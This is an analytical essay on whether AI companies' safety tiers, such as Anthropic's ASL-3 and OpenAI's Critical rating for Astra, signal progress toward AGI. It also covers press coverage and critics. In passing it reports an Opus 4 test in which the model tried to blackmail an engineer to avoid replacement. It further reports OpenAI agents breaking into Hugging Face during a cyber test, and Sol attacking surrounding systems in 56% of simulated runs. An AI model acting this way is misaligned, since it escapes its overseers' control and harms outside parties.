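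The safeguards target specific harms. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the limits it had placed on Claude Opus 4's use as "narrowly focused" on stopping help with certain weapons-related tasks. OpenAI made Astra refuse to write working demonstrations of software attacks but let it review code and fix flaws. Neither company restricted its model's ability to write reports, build spreadsheets or plan projects, which would matter much more to whether the model counted as AGI.

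OpenAI's August statement about slowing its work is better evidence for the view. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in and the early findings about Astra as its main reasons, but it added that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made stronger safeguards more urgent. The company was accepting a real disadvantage partly because of its general rate of progress, which makes the statement more useful to a forecaster than a restriction on hacking tools. The concern about rapid progress is also separate from the tier, because it would have applied even if Astra had been poor at cybersecurity.

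### Greg Brockman and the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the most prominent claim about AGI around any of these announcements. On 3 September 2026, two days after OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, he ended a press briefing on the model's release with "Welcome to the AGI era." Someone following the news that week could easily have concluded that Astra was AGI because it was Critical, or the other way round.

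Brockman gave different reasons. He told reporters that computer use was a particularly important part of what was new in Astra, which can operate ordinary software through the screen much as a person does. According to Forlini, he thought this ability could mark the start of the AGI era. He said AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected, and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Forlini covered the Critical designation later in her article, as a reason for restricting access.

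He made a similar case in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the launch. When the interviewer asked whether AGI required a model that keeps learning, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that what mattered was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs, not how it did so. Later he said that computer use had "really crossed the threshold for me". This was a personal threshold, separate from OpenAI's tiers. OpenAI does not assign High or Critical for computer use, so Astra could have become just as good at it without changing tier.

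Brockman was also giving a personal opinion. When a reporter at the briefing asked him whether Astra's release meant that AGI had arrived, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's launch post did not call the model AGI.

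Under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, declaring AGI would have had contractual consequences for OpenAI. By September 2026 the company could use the word freely, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) argued that Brockman was using it as a marketing term, with nothing to lose. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The Critical designation had greater drawbacks for OpenAI than the AGI claim did, but it concerned hacking, so its credibility does not extend to Brockman's claim.

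His claim needs separate evidence, and some of it is impressive. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, using OpenAI's preferred setup. On the standard setup, it scored 66%, while Sol had scored only 7.8%. However, the setup can greatly affect the score. Nvidia had recently reached 100% on the test's public tasks by giving Claude Opus 5 extra memory and tools, although the model scored only about 30% without them.

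The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, praised Astra's result as meaningful progress but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported this in September 2026 along with criticism from two researchers. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said the test measures one part of intelligence and that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, thought no benchmark could establish a claim of AGI until the term had a more stable definition.

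The charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so GDPval would have been more relevant than ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI did publish results on other professional tasks, including AutomationBench, where Astra scored 41.4% and Sol scored 18.1%. That is a large improvement but still far from a perfect score. These results do not show that Astra met the charter's definition, though it may have been close to AGI by looser ones.

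### Other people who connected the two

Two other chief executives commented on AGI around the same time. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, but he also called it an "irrelevant marketing term" and saw no significance in declaring it. Information Age reported both remarks but did not quote either man citing a safety tier.

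The commentator Stefan Bauschard took Brockman's claim more seriously than most. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), he compared Astra to the first smartphone, which began an era without having every feature of later ones. He called Astra "proto-AGI" because of its advances in acting independently, using computers, learning quickly, reasoning for long periods and modeling its surroundings. He didn't list the Critical designation among his reasons.

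Lovely's May 2025 article on Anthropic came closer to connecting a tier with AGI. He described the ASL-3 announcement and then noted that many people in the industry expected human-level AI soon. A safety researcher at a leading AI company had told him that voluntary commitments would work only until companies got close to human-level AI, when competition would override them. Lovely therefore treated the possibility that AGI was near as a reason to doubt that companies would keep their safety promises, and he did not use ASL-3 to estimate when AGI would arrive.

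### What the news reports told readers

News coverage might still give readers the impression that a higher tier means AGI is near. Eight reports on three of the announcements give some idea of how often journalists made that connection. Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) covers Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Nolan's report in Fortune and Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) cover ChatGPT agent. The other five are about Astra. Axios covered the designation on 1 September, and Forlini, TechRepublic, TechSpot and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered the release.

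| Report | Subject | Mentions AGI | Precautionary wording | Describes the tier as a level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouse, TechRepublic | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | No | Kept | Yes |
| Nolan, Fortune | ChatGPT agent, High | No | Kept in the text, lost in the headline | Yes |
| Semafor | ChatGPT agent, High | No | Kept in the text, lost in the headline | No |
| Axios, 1 September | Astra, Critical designation | No | Not applicable | Yes |
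| Forlini, Fortune | Astra, release | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Axios, 3 September | Astra, release | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| TechRepublic, 4 September | Astra, release | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| TechSpot | Astra, release | Yes | Not applicable | No |

Four of the eight reports mention AGI, and all four cover the release at which Brockman brought it up. The other four cover only a designation. Fortune, Axios and TechRepublic each have one report in each group, so the difference probably has more to do with Brockman's briefing than with the outlets.

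No report in the sample argued that a tier was evidence of AGI. TechSpot came closest. It mentioned the "era of AGI" and the Critical threshold within a few sentences of each other at the start of its article, so a hurried reader could have taken one as support for the other. TechRepublic instead listed Astra's cybersecurity abilities among the things that made it harder to tell how much the model proved about AGI.

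All three reports on precautionary designations said the company was unsure, but both headlines about ChatGPT agent were more definite than the articles under them. Nolan's headline said the product "has the ability" to help with bioweapons, though her article later quoted Barak saying that OpenAI could not be certain of this. Semafor's headline said the model "raises" the risk of bioterror, while its first sentence said it "might". Crouse erred slightly in the other direction by writing that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" Anthropic's threshold, when the company had said only that it did not yet know whether the model had.

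Three of the eight reports described a tier as a level of risk, though none mistook a set of safeguards for an ability. Crouse referred to "level 3 risks", Nolan wrote that OpenAI had classed ChatGPT agent as high risk, and Axios reported that Astra was the first model to pose a Critical risk. OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do before the company adds protections. The risk to the public also depends on how well those protections work, which is why OpenAI could release Astra while still rating it Critical. OpenAI had also assessed only its own models, so it could not have known whether another company's model had reached that tier first.

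Eight reports, only one of them about ASL-3, are too few to show how the press as a whole behaved. Other coverage of ASL-3 varied in quality. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), in TIME, opened by saying that the newest models "might be capable" of helping terrorists, and a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW included Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. But Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* (2025) wrongly presented ASL-3 as Anthropic's response to a fictional test in which Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Anthropic had activated the safeguards because of weapons risks. A reader of that article would have thought ASL-3 meant that a model had begun to resist human control, a far more alarming finding that many people would associate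 with AGI.

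## The view that safety level numbers are a scale of intelligence

People also connect Anthropic's safety levels with AGI because the levels are numbered. The company's models were at ASL-2 in 2024 and one of them moved to ASL-3 in 2025, so people can easily picture a scale that runs from simple software to superhuman machines. On this view, each announcement measures how far AI has advanced, and ASL-4 is the next milestone.

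This view has good support in Anthropic's early documents and in what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said about the higher levels. The company's later policies support it much less.

### How Anthropic first described the levels

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, defined the levels as "AI capability thresholds that represent increasing potential risks" (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but that it was useful, colloquially, to call a model ASL-3 if its abilities required those measures. The rest of the policy mostly followed the looser usage. It classified Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, as ASL-2 and defined an "ASL-3 model" by what the model could do.

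The testing schedule also linked the levels to general progress. A fourfold increase in effective training compute already triggered new tests in 2023, but at the time Anthropic tracked that increase with general measures, such as how accurately a model predicts unfamiliar text. A reader could reasonably picture models reaching the levels in order as they improved on a single general scale. But Anthropic did not know how much improvement would bring a model to ASL-3, and wrote that it was unclear how much scaling would make a model significantly dangerous.

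Anthropic published a short summary of the levels with the policy. Amodei described them again in November 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), this time including ASL-5.

| Level | Anthropic's summary, September 2023 | Amodei, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | "No meaningful catastrophic risk", as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer |
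| ASL-2 | "Early signs of dangerous capabilities", but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Models "not smart enough" to copy themselves unaided or to add much to what Google offers on weapons |
| ASL-3 | Models that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" or have "low-level autonomous capabilities" | Models that make attackers other than states more capable |
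| ASL-4 | Not yet defined, but probably "qualitative escalations in catastrophic misuse potential and autonomy" | Models that help a state that already has expertise, become the main source of a risk, or speed up AI research to some degree |
| ASL-5 | Not yet defined | Models that could "exceed humanity in their ability to do any of these tasks" |

Amodei's description of ASL-5 is the best evidence that a higher safety level means a system is closer to AGI. By "these tasks" he meant the ones Anthropic tests for, including helping to make weapons and doing AI research. A system that outdid humanity at all of them would very likely meet most definitions of AGI, or could soon help build a system that did. But "any" can also mean "at least one", and a system that surpassed humanity only at designing weapons would then be ASL-5 but well short of AGI.

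In 2023, Anthropic made a similar guess about ASL-4. It thought such a system would be "more capable than the best humans in some key areas of concern", though not in every area, and that a system able to automate all scientific research might belong at a higher level. Anthropic warned that these guesses were so speculative that the final levels would probably look quite different.

Well-informed people have talked about the levels as stages that AI reaches over time. Lex Fridman asked Amodei for his "timeline" for ASL-3 and ASL-4. Amodei replied that he would not be surprised if Anthropic "hit ASL-3 next year" and would be very surprised if it took until 2030. Anthropic did designate a model ASL-3 the next year, although as a precaution. When Michael Froman interviewed Amodei for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Froman said, "We're at level two now", and Amodei agreed.

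Even in the early documents, however, the levels ranked danger. Under the 2023 policy, a model could reach ASL-3 by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse or by passing at least half of a set of autonomy tests. Sample tests included setting up a fake version of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys, and adding a feature to widely used web software. Each would take a competent specialist between two and eight hours, and the model passed if it succeeded once in ten attempts. A model that knew a great deal of virology and one that was only a capable programmer could therefore have had the same number.

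A model's level could also fall without any change in the model. Anthropic measured risk against what people could do without advanced AI, so an ASL-3 model might return to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS criticised Anthropic for sometimes using such relative thresholds, because the baseline is uncertain and may shift. IAPS was concerned about how much risk the company would tolerate, but a shifting baseline also makes the levels harder to use as a measure of intelligence.

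### What biosafety levels classify

Anthropic modelled its levels "loosely" on biosafety levels (BSLs), the four US standards for handling dangerous biological material. A biosafety level describes the working practices, equipment, building design and training a laboratory needs for particular experiments. Virginia Tech tells its researchers that the level "is not a designation, or synonym, for the organism(s) being used". Biologists separately sort organisms into four risk groups, according to how severe a disease they cause and whether doctors can prevent or treat it.

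Rabies shows why the two systems are separate. Most authorities place the virus in Risk Group 3, but the main US manual assigns it to BSL-2 because effective preventive treatment exists, according to *Biosafety of rabies virus and related lyssaviruses*, a 2026 review. Many activities with live virus still require BSL-3 because the disease is severe and workers might inhale the virus.

The level can also change with the task. In 2020, US guidance allowed laboratories to do routine tests for the virus that causes COVID-19 at BSL-2, but *Laboratory diagnosis of emerging human coronavirus infections* advised ordinary diagnostic laboratories not to grow it in cell cultures. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, published in July 2026, provides a grid that laboratory staff can use to find the level from the organism's risk group and the riskiness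 of the procedure. An organism in Risk Group 3 usually needs BSL-3, but a low-risk procedure may qualify for an intermediate "BSL-2+" under strict conditions.

A higher biosafety level does not mean a more complex organism. Berkeley Lab lists a form of *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium with about 4,000 genes, in the lowest risk group. Ebola virus has seven genes, but work with it requires BSL-4, according to *Biosecurity and Diagnosis of Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers*.

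The steps between levels are also uneven. BSL-1 may require little more than hand-washing and basic protective equipment. Moving from BSL-3 to BSL-4 adds a separate building or isolated zone with its own air supply, and showers for everyone who leaves, according to a North Dakota State University chart. Workers must also use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. These precautions have no common unit, so it makes no sense to call BSL-4 twice as much of anything as BSL-2.

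Anthropic's comparison works well for safeguards. On the same chart, an organism closely related to one that needs BSL-4 also gets BSL-4 until there are enough data to reassign it. Anthropic similarly applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. One virus may also need different precautions for different procedures, and since October 2024 Anthropic has allowed different ASL-3 safeguards for the public and for trusted users of the same model.

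The comparison with biosafety levels is less helpful for judging AI progress. BSL-4 covers pathogens that already exist, while Anthropic's higher levels were for systems that nobody had built. Biosafety levels also stop at four, but Anthropic expected to need levels beyond ASL-4.

AI models also tend to become more capable with each generation, whereas pathogens do not appear in order of danger. A developer will usually reach a lower safety level before a higher one, and the model at the higher level will usually be newer and more capable overall. The numbers therefore roughly follow the order of general ability, but they don't measure how far apart the models are.

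Biologists have had trouble with numbered levels too, because people assumed that an organism's risk group automatically determined the laboratory's biosafety level. The World Health Organization replaced the numbers with descriptive names in the fourth edition of its biosafety manual. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, "heightened control measures" now covers the material once covered by BSL-2 and BSL-3, and "maximum containment measures" covers the material once covered by BSL-4.

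### How Anthropic changed the levels

Anthropic has moved away from its own ranked levels in stages. In October 2024, it limited the term "ASL" to safeguards. Anthropic later explained that this let it match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". Reaching one capability threshold could now require stronger safeguards without implying anything about the model's other capabilities.

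The same revision changed what counted towards ASL-3. Anthropic decided that the autonomous abilities in its 2023 tests did not need ASL-3 safeguards, and made them a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing and faster preparation. A model that passed half of the autonomy tests would have been ASL-3 in September 2023 but not, on that result alone, in November 2024.

Anthropic continued to describe models by safety level after it changed the definition. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still introduced ASL-1 as the level for models with "very basic capabilities". A few weeks later, Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Fridman that "today's models are what's called ASL-2". It is understandable, then, that journalists and forecasters talk about ASL-3 models.

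The March 2025 revision further weakened the case for treating the levels as a scale of intelligence. Amodei had praised leaving ASL-4 unspecified until the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic now dropped its 2023 promise to define the next level by then, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A scale of intelligence would need them to be grouped that way. If a model can become dangerous in biology long before it can automate AI research, or the other way round, a single number can't describe its abilities in both.

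Anthropic numbered the new thresholds separately from the safeguards. Its two weapons thresholds were CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and its AI research thresholds were AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. These numbers did not always match the safeguard levels. AI R&D-4, for example, required ASL-3 security. Reaching a threshold could also move a model up two levels at once.

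Anthropic also kept adjusting the safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it removed all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only those working for a highly capable state, so ASL-3 required slightly less protection at the end of May than at the beginning. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the weapons risk.

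### Opus 4 at ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 at ASL-2

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The levels match the order of the two models' abilities, since Anthropic described Opus 4 as stronger in general. But if the levels measured intelligence, Sonnet 4 would be no better than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, which was also at ASL-2. Sonnet 4 was in fact an improvement over Sonnet 3.7.

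The gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reported at launch that Sonnet 4, the model at the lower safety level, scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while Opus 4 scored 72.5%. This test measures how well models fix real software bugs, a commercially important kind of work. The difference was much clearer in weapons-related tests, where Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

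Sonnet 4's level also doesn't show how close the model was to needing ASL-3. Its scores on the two long virology tasks fell between Anthropic's cutoffs for lacking the ability and for having it. Anthropic judged from all the evidence that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, and that may well have been correct. But a model that scored close to zero would have received the same level.

To choose each model's safety level, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training as well as the finished model. Some versions did better on weapons tests, and others did better on cybersecurity or autonomy. To be cautious, the company gave the executives who made the decision the scores of every version. This makes sense for safety, because a strong result from any version is a warning of what the model might be able to do. But it is an odd way to measure intelligence, since an unreleased version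 could help determine the level of a released one. The uneven results also suggest that these abilities do not always improve together, even during the training of a single model.

### Waiting for ASL-4

Since February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only for the safeguards it already has in place, because it found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Its current table of thresholds has no ASL-4, so Anthropic could build a far more capable model, and find it far more dangerous, without announcing ASL-4.

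In March 2025, Anthropic expected that a model able to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme would need ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to define later. The closest equivalent in its July 2026 policy is a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", covering more kinds of use. Anthropic could therefore release a model that crosses the old ASL-4 threshold under safeguards that still have "ASL-3" in their name.

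Other labels containing a four could cause false alarms. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, though it was finding this harder to rule out with confidence. A headline saying that a later model had reached "level 4" in AI research could easily have sounded like news of ASL-4. The July 2026 policy also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for some future models, but SL4 belongs to a separate security scale created by the research organisation RAND.

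Models have improved while the ASL number has stayed the same. Fourteen months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic was still describing its weapons protections as ASL-3. Someone using the number to measure AI progress would have seen none between Opus 4 and the much more capable models of mid-2026. The absence of an ASL-4 announcement is therefore not evidence that AGI is far away.

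## The view that the announcements record caution about narrow dangers

If a safety tier does not measure intelligence, it may only record what worried a company and how careful the company chose to be. Sceptics can point to how few dangers the tiers cover, how companies decide when to apply them, and what companies gain from the publicity. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

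### A few dangers, but many skills

Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment measures are narrow even as protections against weapons. Anthropic designed them to block extended help with the whole process of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when that help adds to what people could already do without a language model. They are not meant to stop Claude from giving out single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or to address problems unrelated to these weapons.

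OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent had a similar focus. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a post for the nonprofit NTI, Teran writes that the company found making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of work with the model. OpenAI therefore concentrated on detecting long patterns of malicious use. It blocks direct requests for weapons help, usually gives only general answers when the information could be either dangerous or useful, and answers most basic science questions normally. These safeguards don't depend on how well the model does unrelated work, such as accounting.

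A model can also reach a high tier while still weak in other areas. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, judged from benchmarks that Astra had many of the usual weaknesses as well as strengths. Bauschard was more enthusiastic but saw no public evidence of open-ended invention or of superiority at most economically valuable work. Neither limitation affected Astra's Critical rating, which required only that it be very good at hacking.

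However, a test of one danger can require many skills. To attack the browser, Astra had to understand a large product's source code and work unaided for more than a day, and both abilities are also useful in ordinary software engineering. ChatGPT agent's most impressive biology results came from finding obscure publications, which is useful in almost any research.

Astra was also strong outside cybersecurity. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. One model cannot show whether dangerous and general skills usually improve together, and Astra did no better than Sol on one of the biology tests. But every model that these companies have moved to a higher tier was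 a broadly trained language model rather than a specialised hacking or weapons program. The scope argument is right about what the tiers are for, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated to general progress.

### One model, two decisions

A company has to choose a tier without knowing exactly what its model can do. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks the model is to be dangerous, how much harm it expects, what stronger safeguards would cost, and how much risk it will accept. All of these can change while the model stays the same.

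Suppose a company tests a model and estimates a 10% chance that it could give an amateur real help with a biological weapon. If it can, the company expects a release under ordinary safeguards to cause $2 billion of harm on average, taking into account that most attempts would fail. Stronger safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm, so their expected benefit is 10% × $2 billion × 80%, or $160 million.

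If the stronger safeguards cost $200 million, including delays and lost customers, the company keeps the ordinary ones. Then it builds the same safeguards for another product, and extending them to this model would cost only $50 million. The company now applies them and announces a higher tier, although it has learned nothing new about the model. A lower tolerance for risk or a better test could also change the decision:

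| Situation | Estimated chance that the model is dangerous | Expected benefit of safeguards | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $160 million | $200 million | Ordinary safeguards |
| Safeguards become cheaper | 10% | $160 million | $50 million | Stronger safeguards |
| Safeguards stay expensive, but the company counts harm double | 10% | $320 million | $200 million | Stronger safeguards |
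| Safeguards are cheap, but a better test lowers the estimate | 2% | $32 million | $50 million | Ordinary safeguards |

Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to apply the higher safeguards, whatever they cost, whenever it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. But cost and tolerance for risk can influence where a company sets its thresholds, how much proof it demands, and whether it acts before its rules require it to.

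Anthropic acted early in this way with Claude Opus 4. Its tests had found that the new classifiers could greatly reduce successful jailbreaks with only moderate extra computing. A company whose safeguards needed more computing might have waited for another model. Changes in the rules can matter just as much. For example, Anthropic stopped counting its autonomy tests towards ASL-3 in October 2024.

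Teran praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk", and called this kind of precaution essential. The standard is sensible for biosecurity, where waiting for proof could be disastrous. But it also means that OpenAI announced the classification before it had the evidence that would have been most useful to forecasters.

Still, even a cautious company needs some reason to suspect danger. In the example, the company would not pay for safeguards on a model it was certain could not help. Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, so it was not raising the tier of every new model. A precautionary designation therefore gives some information about the model, though an outsider can't tell how much without knowing how easily the company becomes worried.

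The argument is also much stronger for Astra in August 2026 than in September. A company with a higher tolerance for risk might have said nothing on the August evidence alone. The September decision rested on working attacks, which no change in OpenAI's tolerance for risk could have produced. Sceptics can still argue that the September finding was only about hacking, but not that it reflected caution.

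### Danger as advertising

Some critics think companies warn about their models partly to sell them. In April 2026, Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos, to a small number of organisations and warned about its cybersecurity abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them "a bomb shelter for $100 million".

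Altman runs OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Less than five months later, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The cases differ because OpenAI made the rest of Astra widely available. Altman had said in April that his company would lean towards broader releases.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier made a similar criticism in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* (2026). He said that many smaller models were just as capable as Mythos, and that the evidence at the time suggested it might not be the "amazing step change in capability" people took it for. Schneier and Altman were talking about a restricted release, and neither was quoted as mentioning a safety tier, but a company could exaggerate a tier finding in the same way.

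Schneier's criticism can be settled by testing, unlike a claim about motives. OpenAI's own tests and Irregular's both showed that Astra was a large improvement over Sol. They did not compare Astra with the best models from other companies, so they cannot show how far ahead of those models it was.

Other critics suspect a political aim. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes the most popular version of this charge as regulatory capture, in which a few well-connected companies persuade governments that nobody else can be trusted with such a dangerous product. Some journalists are also suspicious. Siddiqui (2026) expressed doubts about OpenAI's talk of slowing down in the headline *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, called AI companies "flawed messengers" whom people could reasonably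 accuse of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture, but he thought their warnings deserved to be taken seriously. He disclosed at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

OpenAI said it announced the August finding about Astra because it thought it important "to be transparent with the public and the safety and security communities". This may well be true, but a company that wanted publicity would probably have said the same thing.

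Alexander offers better evidence that the warnings are sincere. He points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is a strong reply to the claim that companies invented the danger for profit, but a weaker one to the claim that they choose the wording and timing of particular announcements for effect, since people can believe a warning and still use it for marketing.

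A desire for publicity explains dramatic wording better than it explains delays and expensive safeguards. OpenAI monitored all public use of Astra with tools for unauthorised behaviour, which it said came at "significant compute cost". About a week after the release, Siddiqui reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. That shortage gave OpenAI another reason to release the model gradually, but it also makes the monitoring harder to dismiss as publicity, because OpenAI was using scarce capacity to check its model while turning away paying customers.

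### Narayanan and Kapoor on AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the more basic objection that there may be no important moment for a tier to signal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. In a later essay for their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, they argued that AGI is not a milestone and that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event".

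Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when a bomb exploded, and its use immediately affected the war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to bring neither a clear moment of success nor immediate effects. A new model affects the economy only as people build products around it, train workers, reorganise companies and write new laws. This process took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. A business told that AGI has arrived still has to find out whether a particular product works for a particular job.

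Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody could recognise AGI on the day of its release. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, but they regard this as a property of the world and not of an AI system, so they think testing a system for it in a laboratory would be absurd. For example, a model cannot outperform medical researchers if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on test scores are easier to apply, but they encourage companies to build models that pass the tests without being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect.

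If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no safety tier, benchmark score or statement by a company's president can signal the arrival of AGI. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by choosing a milestone that can be tested for. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has a question about when machines will match people on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A tier announcement could be evidence about such a milestone, though Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that reaching it mattered much.

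Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out in 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 a kind of AGI, though OpenAI had not even rated it High. The week of Astra's release was a better test of their argument, because OpenAI made a Critical designation and Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" within two days of each other. Only the designation came with rules about who could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities and how OpenAI had to monitor the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted this, though a week is far too short to test their claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

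A single model is unlikely to change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model such as Astra does not refute that view. Some of their examples now look dated, however. In 2025 they noted that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, and in 2026 OpenAI promoted Astra with everyday tasks such as filling in forms and hunting for an apartment.

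The events of 2026 raised a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. They define capability as how well a system solves the tasks it is given, and power as its ability to change the world around it. Power, they say, depends on the access people allow the system. OpenAI's first response to the possible Critical finding fits this account well, because it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools without changing its abilities.

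But a model that is good at hacking may be able to gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face this way during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later built a simulation of that test to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result suggests that better training can reduce the problem. Even so, capability is hardest to separate from power in hacking, the ability that OpenAI rated Critical.

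A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its author thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and believes it might. Someone who agrees could want to know when very capable systems will arrive, even if the economy takes decades to adjust.

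Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception, for AI that improves itself. They doubt that AI systems will be able to improve their successors without limit, but they admit that they could be wrong and that the effects might then be sudden, so they want early warning systems for self-improvement. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this danger, because AGI could arrive long before or long after such self-improvement.

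## The view that only the AI research thresholds bear on AGI

The fourth view starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for self-improving AI. People who hold this view can agree that a finding about weapons or hacking reveals little about AGI, but they think a finding about AI research reveals more, because AI research is the work that would produce AGI. Unlike a model that helps someone grow a virus, a model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up AI development by helping to build its successor, which might do that work even better.

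METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which this kind of automation compresses many years of progress into months. Even a much smaller speed-up would matter to a forecast. Suppose AGI is six years away at the original pace of progress. If automation permanently doubles that pace, AGI arrives in three years. If progress runs at twice the original pace in the first year and four times the original pace in the second, AGI arrives in two. A finding about biology would not by itself change any of these dates.

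The companies give similar reasons for the thresholds. OpenAI tracks self-improvement separately because it could cause a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". Anthropic warns that faster AI research alone could make all the other dangers in its policy develop very quickly.

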